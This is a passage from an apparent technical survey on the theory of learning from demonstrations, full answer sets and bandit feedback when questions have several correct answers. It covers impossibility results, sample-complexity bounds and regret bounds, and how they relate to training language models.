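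### A demonstrator who never shows the useful answer

With only three possible answers, a class of rules can be very easy to learn when the learner sees every correct answer to each question, but impossible to learn when it sees just one. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with infinitely many questions and two kinds of rule. Under the first kind, the correct answers are 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the second, the correct answers are always 2 and 3.

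The full set of correct answers to one question is enough to learn this class. If the set contains 1, the learner can answer 1 to every question, and otherwise it can answer 2 to every question. A single yes-or-no check of whether 1 is correct is also enough.

Now suppose the demonstrator never shows 1. The demonstrations are a series of 2s and 3s, and both kinds of rule could have produced the same series. For a new question, three cases can then be equally likely:

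| Correct answers | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 1 and 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 2 and 3 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

Each answer is wrong in one case out of three, so no learner can get its error on new questions below 1/3. More demonstrations don't help unless they cover the exact questions the learner will face. Similarly, readers of a textbook that never uses the quadratic formula can't tell whether the formula is allowed.

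This result is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' bound, which depends on the number of rules. With *n* questions, this class has 2^*n* + 1 rules, so the bound on the error after *m* demonstrations is at least 11*n*/*m*. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until there are more than 11 demonstrations for every possible question.

The impossibility also depends on the demonstrator, because a learner that saw even one demonstration with the answer 1 would know that 1 is always correct.

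### Why demonstrations can take so many more examples

Even when a class is learnable from demonstrations, it may need many more of them than full sets. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Hanneke and colleagues' upper bounds are

full sets: *d*(*H*) / ε

demonstrations: *d*(*I*) / ε^ℓ

The exponent ℓ is also provably necessary for some classes. With two correct answers per question and a target error of 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and 1/ε² is 10,000. These numbers illustrate how the bounds grow but aren't actual sample sizes, since the explicit lower bound applies only to errors of at most 1/256.

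The square comes from how rules can conflict. Suppose that, for a new question, every answer is wrong under at least 1% of the remaining rules. Pick three of these rules at random. One of them accepts at most two answers, and the chance that the other two each reject a different one of these, leaving the three rules with no answer in common, is at least 0.01 × 0.01. Demonstrations help by making such conflicts rare. To guarantee an error below 1%, the learner has to get the chance of such a conflict below 1 in 10,000.

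The proof that the exponent is necessary uses questions arranged in a grid. For ℓ = 2, the grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, and each cell is a question with possible answers 1 and 2. A coin flip decides each cell's main answer, which is always correct and is the one the demonstrator shows. The other answer is also correct, except in one hidden column, where 1 is correct only if it is the main answer, and in one hidden row, where 2 is correct only if it is the main answer.

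In a cell without a demonstration, the learner misses the main answer half the time. This is an error only if the cell is in the relevant hidden line, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the error rate in such cells is 1/(2*n*). Demonstrations contain no information about the hidden lines, so the learner can improve only by seeing more cells. But a full set of correct answers that lacks 1 reveals the hidden column. The learner can then answer 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else, and be wrong in at most one cell. Checking whether 1 is correct in each training cell reveals the column just as fast.

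| Grid | Target error | Full sets or checks until the column appears, on average | Random demonstrations to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 1% | 50 | about 430 |
| 250 × 250 | 0.1% | 500 | about 43,000 |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many full sets but 100 times as many demonstrations. The demonstrations have to cover half the cells in each grid.

However, Hanneke and colleagues describe a class for which the number of demonstrations needed grows only as 1/ε. In this class, one question has ℓ correct answers and every other question has one.

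### When none of the rules is exactly right

The results so far for full sets and demonstrations assume that the true rule is in the learner's class. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, drop this assumption in the setting where questions arrive one at a time. They compare the learner with the best rule in the class, which counts as wrong whenever its set of answers differs from the true set. The learner's *regret* is how many more mistakes it makes than that rule.

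After *T* questions, regret can grow in proportion to *T* if the learner sees only demonstrations, even when there are only three rules. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was correct, regret grows at most in proportion to √*T*, ignoring a logarithmic factor and the size of the problem. If it sees the full set of correct answers for each question, regret stays constant for some classes of rules. Pour and colleagues compare demonstrations alone to the data used to train language models, and the added feedback to users' reactions.

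A small example shows why learning from demonstrations alone can work badly. Three rules accept the answers {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The valid set is actually {1, 2} for two thirds of the questions and {3} for the rest, and the demonstrator shows all three answers equally often. The best rule is to always answer 1 or 2, which is wrong for a third of the questions. But the demonstrations would look the same if the answer valid on its own were 1 or 2 instead of 3, so the learner can't tell which rule is best. A learner that picks evenly among the three answers is wrong 4/9 of the time, or 1/9 more often than the best rule. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in such a class no learner can guarantee a gap smaller than 1/9, however many demonstrations it trains on.

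### How closely the theory matches real training

Each kind of feedback resembles one of the training methods in the earlier sections, but none is an exact match.

| Feedback in the theory | Closest training method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Fixed-trace supervision | A trace also records the steps |
| Full set | Flexible supervision | Lists of valid answers are often incomplete |
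| Bandit feedback | Outcome-based supervision with a validity check | Networks usually make many attempts per question |

The bounds also describe the worst case, with the hardest class of rules and the least helpful demonstrator. A data set written by many authors is less likely to leave out a useful answer. Traces from a single algorithm are closer to the worst case, since a fixed tie-breaking rule can exclude most valid answers. But such an algorithm is also simple, and maximum likelihood works well when the learner can represent how the demonstrator chooses. This fits the experiments in which networks learned a consistent tie-breaking rule from the input and did better than networks trained on randomly chosen solutions.

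The limit on the number of correct answers is a more serious restriction. For Sudokus with up to 50 solutions and an error of 0.01, 1/ε^ℓ is 10¹⁰⁰, too large to be a useful guide to how much data a network needs. Proofs in ordinary language have practically unlimited correct wordings. Hanneke and colleagues show that without a fixed limit, no dimension of the usual kind, which depends only on finite parts of the class, can determine what is learnable. Joshi and colleagues' bound covers tasks without such a limit, but only if the list of possible rules is finite.

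All of these papers treat a whole answer as a single choice, even a proof of several thousand tokens. The theory therefore can't distinguish training on intermediate steps from training on the final answer. It also leaves out the second penalty from the flow example, where the target for a later step no longer fits what the network has already done.

Treating each answer as a single choice matters most for bandit feedback. Hanneke and colleagues' learner proposes training answers at random, and their bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. That factor is small when there are three possible answers. But there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, and random proposals would almost never be correct. Reward training of language models usually avoids this problem because a pretrained model's attempts are much better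 than random.
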